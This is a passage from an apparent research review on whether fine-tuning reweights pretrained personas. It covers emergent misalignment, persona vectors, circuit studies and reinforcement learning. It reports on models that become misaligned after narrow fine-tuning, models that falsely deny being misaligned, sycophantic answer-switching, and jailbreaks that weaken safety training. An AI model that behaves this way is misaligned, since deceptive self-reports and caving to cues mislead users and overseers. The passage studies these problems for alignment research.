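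The most influential feature was one they call the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. Several other influential features related to sarcasm or satire.

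The feature's activity also rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment. A small increase in M's weight might look like this before M produces answers often enough for a test to catch it.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In the supervised experiments, another model had been instructed to write incorrect examples, so the trained model might have learned a malicious character from the text. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than written examples. Even so, new characters, such as a "bad boy" persona, sometimes appeared by name in the model's reasoning.

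Good behaviour came back quickly. After training on 6,000 insecure examples, the model needed only 35 steps on secure code, with four examples in each, for misaligned answers to fall to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. Bayes' rule applied example by example could not produce so quick a recovery, because each insecure sample multiplies the odds of M against H by 80 and each secure one divides them by only about five. Reweighting to match the frequencies in the new data could produce it, and so could a re-ranking, since one upgrade by ¬φ restores H to the top. The recovery therefore suggests that the helpful character had survived, but it doesn't favour either reweighting or re-ranking.

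Chen and colleagues (2025) found a simpler way to locate traits, which *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes. To find the persona vector for evil, for example, they prompt the model to be evil and then to be harmless, and subtract its average internal activity during the harmless responses from the average during the evil ones. Adding a multiple of this vector makes later responses more evil. Chen and colleagues did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. According to Marks and colleagues, system prompts, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning all shift a model along these same vectors, which supports the idea that training and prompting act on one set of weights.

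The vectors appear early. In OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract them after 0.22% of pretraining, and those early vectors still steered the finished assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that such vectors are "gateway features", which open up behaviours already encoded in the network's parameters. (Some features do exist only after fine-tuning.)

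Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions designed to bring out differences between the roles. They then averaged each model's internal activity for each role and looked for the main directions in which these averages differed. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant was almost at the professional end. On the next nine directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

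Lu and colleagues also had access to the base version of one of the models, Gemma 2 27B. They fed it responses written by the tuned version and found nearly identical directions, so the axis probably existed before Assistant training. Fine-tuning seems to have set the model's position on it.

### A list of characters or a space of traits?

These experiments find directions along which a model can move by any amount, whereas the three-persona example has separate characters. The two can be compatible if each persona corresponds to a point in the network's space of internal states, and the actual state is the average of those points, weighted by the persona weights. With three personas, the possible states fill a triangle. Moving weight from H to M moves the state parallel to one side, and that direction is a persona vector.

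The two accounts predict different behaviour from a model halfway between helpful and malicious. An equal mixture of H and M sometimes gives a helpful answer and sometimes a malicious one, while a model halfway along a trait direction might give answers that are all slightly nasty. Emergently misaligned models look more like the mixture, since most of their answers are normal and a few are appalling. But studies of these models usually count answers that cross a threshold, which makes mild nastiness easy to miss.

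Mixing and steering also differ beyond the corners of the triangle. A weight can't exceed 1, so a mixture can't move any further towards M once M has all the weight, but steering can. When Lu and colleagues steered the models moderately away from the Assistant, the models became more likely to adopt other identities. When steered further, they often slipped into a mystical, theatrical style without being asked to.

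Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, captured 70% of the variation among the roles. Hundreds of unrelated characters would need far more, so the roles must be built largely from shared traits. Kang and colleagues' version of the mixture formula allows for this by replacing the sum with an integral, which treats a persona as a point in a continuous space. That fits the internal evidence better than a list of separate personas does. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because if every combination of traits counts as a persona, almost any change in character counts as reweighting.

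### Could the theory have explained the opposite result?

Most of these explanations came after the results they explain. A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post suspected hindsight, arguing that the theory would also have seemed confirmed if the model had stayed well-meaning, since most insecure code is merely careless. The commenter asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

Part of the author's reply was that the data doesn't look like ordinary carelessness. In one example, picked at random, the assistant has to fill in a few missing lines of a health app. It loads the user's data with a Python function whose documentation warns in a large red box against using it on untrusted data. The bird names are even stronger evidence, because someone who uses them is much more likely than average to be from the 19th century, and the theory would have had trouble explaining a model that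 stayed modern. The commenter conceded that the opposite result would have been harder to explain in this case, but noted that the internet is vast and may contain subcultures fond of old bird names.

The three-persona example can show how much the results depend on each side's assumptions. The table gives the rate of harmful wishes in answers to unrelated questions after Bayesian conditioning on insecure samples.

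| Assumption | No samples | 1 sample | 3 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before (C writes insecure code 20% of the time, M 80%) | 2.5% | 21% | 46% | 50% |
| Malicious coders are 100 times rarer, careless ones more common | 0.03% | 0.3% | 5% | 50% |
| C writes insecure code 75% of the time, M 80% | 2.5% | 9% | 10% | 14% |
| C writes insecure code 80% of the time, M 20% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

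Assuming malicious coders are rarer only delays the result, because enough evidence outweighs any base rate above zero. How often each kind of coder inserts this sort of vulnerability matters more. If careless coders do so almost as often as malicious ones, the model becomes malicious slowly. If careless coders do so more often, perhaps because malicious coders take care to avoid suspicion, training on insecure code makes the model *less* malicious, and the result the commenter imagined would have been the correct prediction.

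So the persona account makes a definite prediction only once somebody has estimated the likelihoods, and the argument about the health app is about those likelihoods. A developer could estimate them before fine-tuning by prompting the base model to write as different kinds of programmer and recording the probability it assigns to the training responses in each role. A forecast made this way would answer the objection much better than another explanation after the fact.

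The third row could also explain the late onset that Schreiber and Goldstein found. After two samples, the rate of insecure code has risen from 23% to 76%, close to its ceiling of 80%, while the rate of harmful wishes is only 9% and eventually approaches 50%. The model learns the task by becoming careless and turns malicious much later. But the likelihood in that row was chosen to fit the delay, which is what the commenter complained about. The theory also did not predict that most of the smaller open models would resist.

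### Changed personas as well as changed weights

Three studies from 2026 complicate the account further, though only Costa and Vicente's questionnaire study gives direct evidence that the personas themselves change. They interpret its results as evidence of persona-model collapse, a decline in a model's ability to tell characters apart and keep them consistent.

Training on secure code also made answers in role less repeatable, but the changes were smaller. When an answer varied between repetitions, it usually moved by one point on the six-point scale, whereas after training on insecure code it often moved by two or more. GPT-4o's ratings for the same character and question ranged over at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after training on insecure code, in 2 after training on secure code and in none before fine-tuning. The same model could still look up numbers in a table without a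 mistake in 300 attempts, so it hadn't lost the ability to follow the response format.

Costa and Vicente also had the original models play toxic characters, and in those roles the models gave care and fairness low ratings. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to care, fairness and nearly everything else. A shift towards the toxic characters tested doesn't explain that pattern.

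The loss of dimensions inside Qwen3 suggests that the components changed, because shifting all the characters equally towards a dark one would not change the number of dimensions. But the loss was modest. The effective number of dimensions fell by 10.5% at the final layer, about 7 percentage points more than after secure training, and the difference averaged only half a point across all 94 layers. Each kind of training was also run only once. Costa and Vicente think reweighting may happen at the same time.

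Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether misaligned models describe themselves as misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned one every time.

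Yet the models in this second group also gave harmful answers. When Weckauff and colleagues took the worst of ten answers to each question, 65% were harmful for the model trained on insecure code, 97% for the one trained on security advice and 92% for the one trained on legal advice. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its harmful answers beside an invented alternative, it picked its own as the one it was more likely to give only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers.

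These results count against the idea that fine-tuning turns a single evil persona up or down, but they don't show that any component persona changed. People who plant hidden flaws in software also tend to deny it, so giving more weight to a deceitful persona would produce much the same behaviour. The personas' weights could also differ between requests for advice and questions about the model itself. A preliminary analysis found that the internal directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles, which suggests that training can move one without the other. In practice, a developer who asks a model whether it is misaligned may get a false denial.

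The broadest of the three studies concerns ordinary fine-tuning. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used the records of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments to measure how well language models predict each person's responses. Base models nearly always did better than their tuned versions. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training, but it has grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

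As with Kang and colleagues' dialogues, concentrating the weights on one persona would produce such a gap, since the Assistant isn't a typical participant in an experiment. Binz and colleagues checked whether the tuned models had merely become more certain of the same answers. If they had, their most probable answer would have matched people's choices as often as before, but it didn't. This rules out greater certainty as the whole explanation, but not a shift of weight to a character who answers differently, which would also change the most probable answer.

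If fine-tuning had left the human components intact and only reduced their weight, adding a participant's age, education and nationality to the prompt should have restored some of that weight and improved the tuned model's predictions. Binz and colleagues tried this and found almost no improvement. But the same information didn't help the base models either, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning damaged anything.

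## Does fine-tuning reuse the mechanisms that pretraining built?

Fine-tuning could make more use of mechanisms that pretraining built, alter them, or build new ones. All three can produce behaviour that looks the same, so researchers compare the network's internals before and after fine-tuning. They have mostly found reuse, along with some additions. But reuse does not by itself show that fine-tuning reweights personas, because many personas can share one mechanism.

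### Comparing a network before and after

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions. A circuit is a set of heads and other parts that together do one job.

Researchers find circuits by patching. They run the model on two slightly different prompts, copy one attention head's activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, that head probably matters for the task. They can also copy activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model, since the two normally have the same architecture.

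The sparse autoencoder that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o learns a dictionary of features for a single model, so comparing features between two models takes a different tool. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models and gives each feature a separate direction in each. If a feature's direction in the base model has zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the tuned one.

### Stronger circuits, wrappers and detours

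Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models keep track of objects. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, for example that the apple is in box F, and the model has to complete "Box F contains the". The base model, Llama-7B, got 66% right. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%, even though their fine-tuning data contained no boxes.

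In Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 heads performed as well as the whole model. The same heads scored 73% and 72% in two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, higher than the full Llama-7B, while random sets of heads scored close to zero. Patching activations from the fine-tuned circuits into Llama-7B also improved its answers. So arithmetic training mostly strengthened a circuit that already existed. It also seems to have extended the circuit, because a new search in the arithmetic models found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

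In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned small networks whose abilities they knew in advance. Suppose a network can count the a's in a string, and a developer fine-tunes it to count b's, using only strings with exactly three more b's than a's. The network can get every answer right by counting the a's and adding three. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a wrapper. They could often remove a wrapper by deleting a few parameters or neurons, and a little more training on a relevant task restored the old ability.

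In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet its parameters hardly changed. The vectors that promote insults and swear words were still in the network, but the model's activations now triggered them less. Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating these vectors.

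Lee helped correct part of this account. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their post-training activations. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer. Slightly more than half of these neurons pushed less towards toxicity than before training, and the rest pushed more. Yang and colleagues got a similar effect without training by shifting activations according to a direction for toxicity that they had found in the pretrained model. Training therefore seems to rely on an existing representation of toxicity, but it does not work by turning off a small group of neurons.

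In 2023, Kotha and colleagues proposed an explanation closer to reweighting, with tasks in place of personas. A model infers from the prompt which task to do, and fine-tuning shifts this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. An ability can then seem lost when the model is just attempting a different task. They translated prompts into languages with little training data, which made the prompts look less like the fine-tuning examples. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) reports that this made the models better at learning from examples in the prompt, but also more likely to produce harmful content.

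### One circuit behind several biases

A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly often switches to a wrong option if the user adds "I think the answer is B." A common explanation is that human raters like agreement, so training on their preferences teaches models to agree with users. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested this by tracking the attention heads responsible for the switch through the stages of training.

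They used four kinds of misleading cue: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example that gives the same question the wrong label. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they reset eight attention heads to the activity they had without the cue. This undid 69% to 92% of the switched answers, while resetting random sets of eight heads undid at most 8%. In two models, they left out one kind of cue when choosing the heads, and resetting those heads still undid 60% to 98% of the switches that cue caused. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

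The circuit seems to come from pretraining. When Gupta and colleagues replaced some of these heads' parameters in aligned models with those of the base models, the aligned models switched answers about as often as before. The base models also followed cues when the prompt was plain text. In chat format, most of them already gave too few correct answers for a cue to mislead them.

Gupta and colleagues changed that by fine-tuning the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue. In chat format, the model then followed cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the same eight heads undid 54% to 73% of the switches. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had a similar effect on how often the model followed cues.

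The base model could also be made to give in more often without training. On questions where an aligned model gave in, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%. The chat roles mattered. On another set of questions that the model could answer with either kind of prompt, it gave in 46% of the time when the turns were labelled with roles and never when the same texts had no labels. Adding one direction to the base model's activations at one layer also raised the rate to 87%, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned version.

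These results could mean that the chat format increases the weight of a deferential assistant persona. They also fit a simpler explanation, in which the model learns to answer questions in chat format and keeps its existing tendency to follow cues. When Gupta and colleagues tested the models in plain text before and after tuning, four of the six were *less* likely to give in after tuning.

Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons with the preceding checkpoint. Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning, in six middle layers of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's sensitivity to it 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. Reinforcement learning evidently changed how strongly the models used the circuit, largely by changing what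 these layers attended to.

The first control experiment failed a test that Gupta and colleagues had set in advance, because in Tulu some random sets of layers moved sensitivity about as far as the chosen six did. Those sets included a layer with an important head from the circuit. New random sets without that layer moved sensitivity less than 30% of the way. The circuit also played only a modest part in sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions.

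### How far fine-tuning moves the network

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The middle layers stayed stable and the last layers changed most. In the largest model, geometric similarity between the base and tuned versions (where 1 is a perfect match) stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 and fell to roughly 0.94 at the end.

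The layers that ordinary fine-tuning changes least can still be useful places to train. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned only the middle layers, the model reached 37.5% accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 28% when they applied the same method to every layer. Fine-tuning therefore need not leave the model's main machinery alone and adjust only the final steps towards choosing words.

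The apparent size of the change also depends on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. After 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the activations in a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. But when Chopra used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the activations into features, the similarity between the original and fine-tuned features was only 0.557.

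Neither number directly measures how far fine-tuning preserved the model's mechanisms. Activations can look similar because they share a large component, even when they differ in small but important ways. Features turn on at a threshold, so a small shift can switch many of them on or off. Chopra's starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, and because the dictionary described that model's features, the comparison couldn't identify wholly new ones. It did detect changes in features unrelated to each task, which suggests that the training had side effects beyond selecting the relevant mechanisms.

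Nuti and colleagues measure the contribution of fine-tuning to a single response. At each layer, they feed the tuned model's current activations to both the pretrained and the tuned version of that layer. The pretrained output is the pretraining part, and the difference between the outputs is the fine-tuning part. If P and F are the sums of these parts over all layers, at the last position in the text, the measure is

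Tuning contribution = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. If P had length 9 and F had length 1, the tuning contribution would be 0.1.

The score was lower for ordinary web text than for chat. In all seven models tested, it also fell under three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. These jailbreaks used translation into rare languages, optimised strings, and long lists of harmful examples. Successful attacks lowered the score more than unsuccessful ones. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, a randomly chosen successful attack would have a lower score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 87% of the time.

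Nuti and colleagues also changed models' behaviour by scaling the fine-tuning part. Increasing it by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The size of this part therefore affects behaviour, and the jailbreak results fit the idea that fine-tuning adds a wrapper that attackers can weaken. But the same calculation can be done for any two models with the same architecture, and a large fine-tuning part could come from stronger activity in old circuits or from new ones.

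### Features that only the tuned model has

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for features that chat-tuning added to Gemma 2 2B. They found that the standard crosscoder greatly overcounts these features. It penalizes the length of each feature's direction, which can shrink the base model's direction to zero even when the base model represents the same concept. They used a crosscoder that instead limits how many features can be active, and most of the chat-only features it found passed further checks.

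One of these features responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user or to particular kinds of request that the model refuses. According to Marks and colleagues, under 1% of the features in this study are specific to the tuned model.

A small share of features can still have a large effect. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from those of the unaltered chat model. Near the start of a response, adding the more chat-specific half of 3,176 candidate features closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%.

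About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Some of them may therefore help to select the Assistant at the right moment, which would make them a new way of using a character learned in pretraining. The crosscoder can't confirm this because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now responds to different text.

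Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may find a disproportionate number of the features a model reuses from pretraining, because these may be easier to interpret than features it learns later. They compare this bias to looking for something only under a streetlight.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives some reason to take the worry seriously. It tested crosscoders on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have known narrow behaviours. A new version, which reserves part of its dictionary for features that the original and fine-tuned models don't share, found a feature behind the behaviour in all ten. The best existing version in the comparison found one in six. But new features aren't always obscure. In Minder and colleagues' improved crosscoder, the most chat-specific features were about as easy to interpret as the other candidates. The figure of under 1% is best read as an estimate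 for one small model and one method.

### A proof that fine-tuning can add a feature

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that fine-tuning can build something new without disturbing what was there. Their network is far simpler than a language model. Given an input x, a list of d numbers, it calculates

f(x) = Σ_i a_i · max(0, w_i · x)

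Each neuron i has a direction w_i, which determines the feature it detects, and an output strength a_i. The correct answer depends on m + 1 features. The network learned m of them perfectly during pretraining. It also has one spare neuron, with a random direction and a tiny length α.

If fine-tuning could change only the output strengths, it would resemble reweighting, although the strengths aren't probabilities. The network could partly compensate for the missing feature by using the old features differently, but some error would remain. To remove that error, the spare neuron has to turn towards the missing feature.

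Boursier and Flammarion let the output strengths adjust much faster than the directions, so the strengths are always at their best values for the current directions. Because the spare neuron is so short, its output strength is large, in proportion to 1/α, and training pushes the neuron about 1/α times as hard. The same push also turns a short vector through a larger angle, again in proportion to 1/α, so the spare neuron turns at a rate proportional to 1/α². If α were 0.01, it would turn 10,000 times as fast as a neuron of length 1, other things being equal, so the old features would hardly move while the new one formed.

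In the limit of very small α and very fast output strengths, let u(t) be the spare neuron's direction at time t and u* the direction of the missing feature, both scaled to length 1. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with high probability,

u(t) · u* ≥ 1 − exp(−c(t − Cm)) for every t ≥ Cm

where c and C are positive constants. The left side is 1 when the directions match exactly. So after a delay proportional to the number of old features, the neuron closes in on the new one exponentially fast. The number of training examples needed grows in proportion to d, however many features pretraining supplied. Learning everything from scratch would need at least on the order of m × d.

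The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, orthogonal features, and d at least on the order of m². The result still refutes the general claim that fine-tuning can only rearrange what pretraining supplied. In simulations with 20 old features, this kind of training learned the new feature with almost no damage to the old ones. Updating every parameter at the same rate distorted the old features and gave worse predictions on new data.

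Evidence from language models is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to gain new abilities from being fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles.

### Masks, simulators and routers

Even if every persona came from pretraining, fine-tuning could add a mechanism outside them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides some evidence of this. When it predicted a coin flip, it favoured heads if tails meant helping to poison a city, but its base model didn't. It did this while completing the user's text, where the Assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking. Marks and colleagues tried 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks that Claude prefers with each of five that it avoids and swapping heads and tails, so a bias towards the word "heads" can't explain the result.

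On one interpretation, the operating-system view, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. In a strict version of this view, the tuned network still only predicts text, while a looser version allows simple additions such as a content filter. A filter could explain another of Marks and colleagues' findings, that Claude always changed the subject when asked to continue a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, even outside the chat format. It explains the coin result less well, because "tails" is a harmless word. On this view, that result would have to come from the Assistant's traits carrying over into other text.

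On the opposing view, the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues call this the shoggoth view, after a tentacled alien creature. The preference for heads would then belong to the network. But if the network had strong goals, we might expect them to show up outside the chat format too, and there Claude mostly behaves like a base model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file.

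A version of reweighting could also explain the coin. If the weights apply to kinds of story as well as kinds of character, fine-tuning could favour stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. The model should then predict heads, whoever is speaking.

The router view falls between the simulator and mask views. It holds that fine-tuning builds a new mechanism for choosing a persona, but that a persona still writes each response. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to do this in more than one way.

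| What fine-tuning changes | Result in this example | Evidence to look for inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Persona weights, equally for all prompts | Bob answers more often on every topic | Old persona features change in strength everywhere |
| The mechanism for choosing a persona | Bob takes over when the Olympics come up | A new circuit detects the topic and activates Bob |
| A component | Alice learns to lie about the Olympics | Alice stays active, but her answer changes |

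Only the last two would satisfy the developer, because shifting weight to Bob everywhere would make the model ignorant of other recent events. With a router, neither persona lies, but the user still gets a false impression. The router still reweights personas, because the components stay the same, but it doesn't have to choose the most probable persona given the evidence. A model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch to whichever persona held their attention, even though no persona had that aim.

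Marks and colleagues think the coin flips and similar observations are weak evidence for choosing between these views. The chat-only features are no stronger, since a feature that responds to a refusal or a chat marker could be part of a router or of the Assistant itself.

### Does a stronger circuit mean a heavier persona?

In the insecure-code example, suppose the careful helper H, the careless coder C and the malicious coder M all use the same circuit to insert vulnerabilities. If fine-tuning strengthens that circuit enough to multiply each persona's odds of inserting a vulnerability by 6.4, H's rate rises from 1% to 6%, C's from 20% to 62% and M's from 80% to 96%. With the persona weights unchanged, the overall rate rises from 9.7% to 24.4%.

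Reweighting can produce the same rate, but unlike strengthening the shared circuit, it also makes harmful wishes more common on unrelated questions. A researcher who compared circuits would find reuse in both cases.

Most of the circuit studies therefore support reweighting only indirectly. They make it unlikely that fine-tuning usually rebuilds a model's abilities from nothing, which would have counted against reweighting. But Prakash and colleagues' result looks more like an improvement to the components, because a better circuit for tracking the contents of boxes would help any persona that had to remember where an object was. Lower toxicity could mean less weight on abusive personas or milder language from all of them. The persona vector studies are more direct evidence because they tie the change to character traits, but they don't show that the components stayed fixed.

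Gupta and colleagues' circuit would suit a repeat of Costa and Vicente's test with named personas. A developer could have the model play a timid student and a stubborn professor, and measure how much a misleading cue changes each one's answers before and after reinforcement learning. If the professor follows the cue more often afterward, the training has probably changed a component.

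## Can reinforcement learning add abilities that the pretrained model lacked?

Reweighting can't create a behaviour whose probability is zero, so if reinforcement learning ever gives a model an ability it lacked, reweighting can't fully explain fine-tuning. Testing this requires first deciding which abilities the pretrained model has, which is difficult.

### One in a billion

A language model gives positive probability to almost every string of text, from gibberish to correct proofs of theorems it has never seen. Statisticians call the set of these strings the support of the model's distribution. If having a correct response in the support were enough to count as an ability, every model could already do everything, and the claim that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities could never be false.

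If a solution takes nine steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, its chance of getting the whole solution right is one in a billion. A developer would need about 700 million samples for an even chance of seeing one complete solution, so training that rewards only complete solutions would have almost nothing to reinforce. But if something raised the success rate of each step to 80%, the model would solve the problem 13% of the time. For practical purposes it would have gained an ability, even though it could already get each step right occasionally.

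*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore replaces the support with "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can produce within realistic limits on sampling, search and training. Li and Liu define capability elicitation as training that reweights behaviours inside this set, and capability creation as training that enlarges it. They also distinguish rare behaviours that turn up whole in repeated sampling from behaviours behind a "barrier", which, like the nine-step solution, need a chain of unlikely intermediate steps.

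Li and Liu acknowledge that the boundary depends on the number of samples allowed, so a solution can be out of reach with a hundred samples but within reach with a million. Still, their definition gives researchers a quantity to measure, the number of attempts the base model would need.

### Curves that cross

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers average this over a set of problems and plot it against k.

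Suppose a model knows two methods, algebra and geometry, and only one of them works on each problem. Algebra always solves 80% of the problems, and geometry always solves the other 20%. The base model picks each method half the time. After reinforcement learning, it picks algebra 99% of the time.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 79% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 88% | 81% |
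| 10 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 93% |

The trained model does better than the base model with one attempt and worse with three or more, although it can use the same methods as before. If training had added a method the base model lacked, the trained model should have stayed ahead on the problems that need that method, however many attempts the base model got. Many people therefore read crossing curves as a sign that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, concentrating its probability on answers it could already produce.

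Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models overtook their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when allowed enough attempts per problem (k). Their mathematics tests compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions trained on automatically checked answers. The trained versions solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. In a separate run, training raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% for a single attempt (pass@1) but lowered it for 256 attempts (pass@256).

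With many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. On a competition test, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. Comparing totals alone would not have shown this, because a trained model that solves fewer problems overall could still have learned ten new ones while losing twenty old ones.

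They have less evidence about the solutions themselves. The base model gave the trained model's solutions high probability, as reweighting predicts, but they checked only two problems. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This fits the Bayesian reading poorly, because the penalty is supposed to protect the base model's variety.

The pass@k curves from before and after training still cross in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem test, that drop would amount to one problem.

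### What a crossing implies about reweighting

If training reweighted the responses to each prompt separately, the curves would never cross. With a reward for correct answers, the KL-penalised optimum raises the success rate on every prompt where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The curves can cross only if the success rate falls on some prompts, so training on one prompt must affect the responses to others.

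Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models this connection as a set of strategies that many prompts share, like the algebra and geometry above. Training multiplies each strategy's weight by a factor that grows with its average success. Liu proves that if every strategy is the only one that works on some prompts, any gain in pass@1 makes the model worse on at least one prompt. If strategies with below-average success are also the only ones that solve the hardest prompts, the base model must have higher pass@k than the trained one once k is large enough. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, training can improve performance on all of them at once.

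Crossing curves are thus some evidence for weights that apply across prompts, as persona weights would. They aren't decisive, because networks also share parameters between prompts, so training on one kind of problem can worsen performance on another even if the model has no fixed set of strategies.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't expand the range of problems a model can solve. But the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies with fixed success rates, and those who think reinforcement learning can add abilities dispute that assumption.

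### Longer training and better rewards

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that they didn't train their models for long enough. The 2025 paper on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) argued that extended training can expand what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left that question open, but in their experiment more steps lowered pass@256, so if longer training helps, the choice of problems and rewards probably matters too.

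This may be because a model that never completes the nine-step problem can still practise on two-step problems, which it solves once in a hundred attempts, and each improvement helps it solve longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, a planned progression of problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

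Another option is to reward partial progress. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B initially produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when the reward was sparse, but a denser reward raised the rate to nearly 50%. On reasoning problems, rewards for intermediate steps led the model to combine fragments of reasoning into valid solutions that differed from the reference ones. At a rate of 0.5%, a few hundred samples from the base model would probably have included the target behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that the form of the reward can determine whether training reinforces a rare behaviour, but not that training can create one that the base model lacked.

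### New combinations of old skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue instead that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. This would be hard to classify as either elicitation or creation, since only the combination is new.

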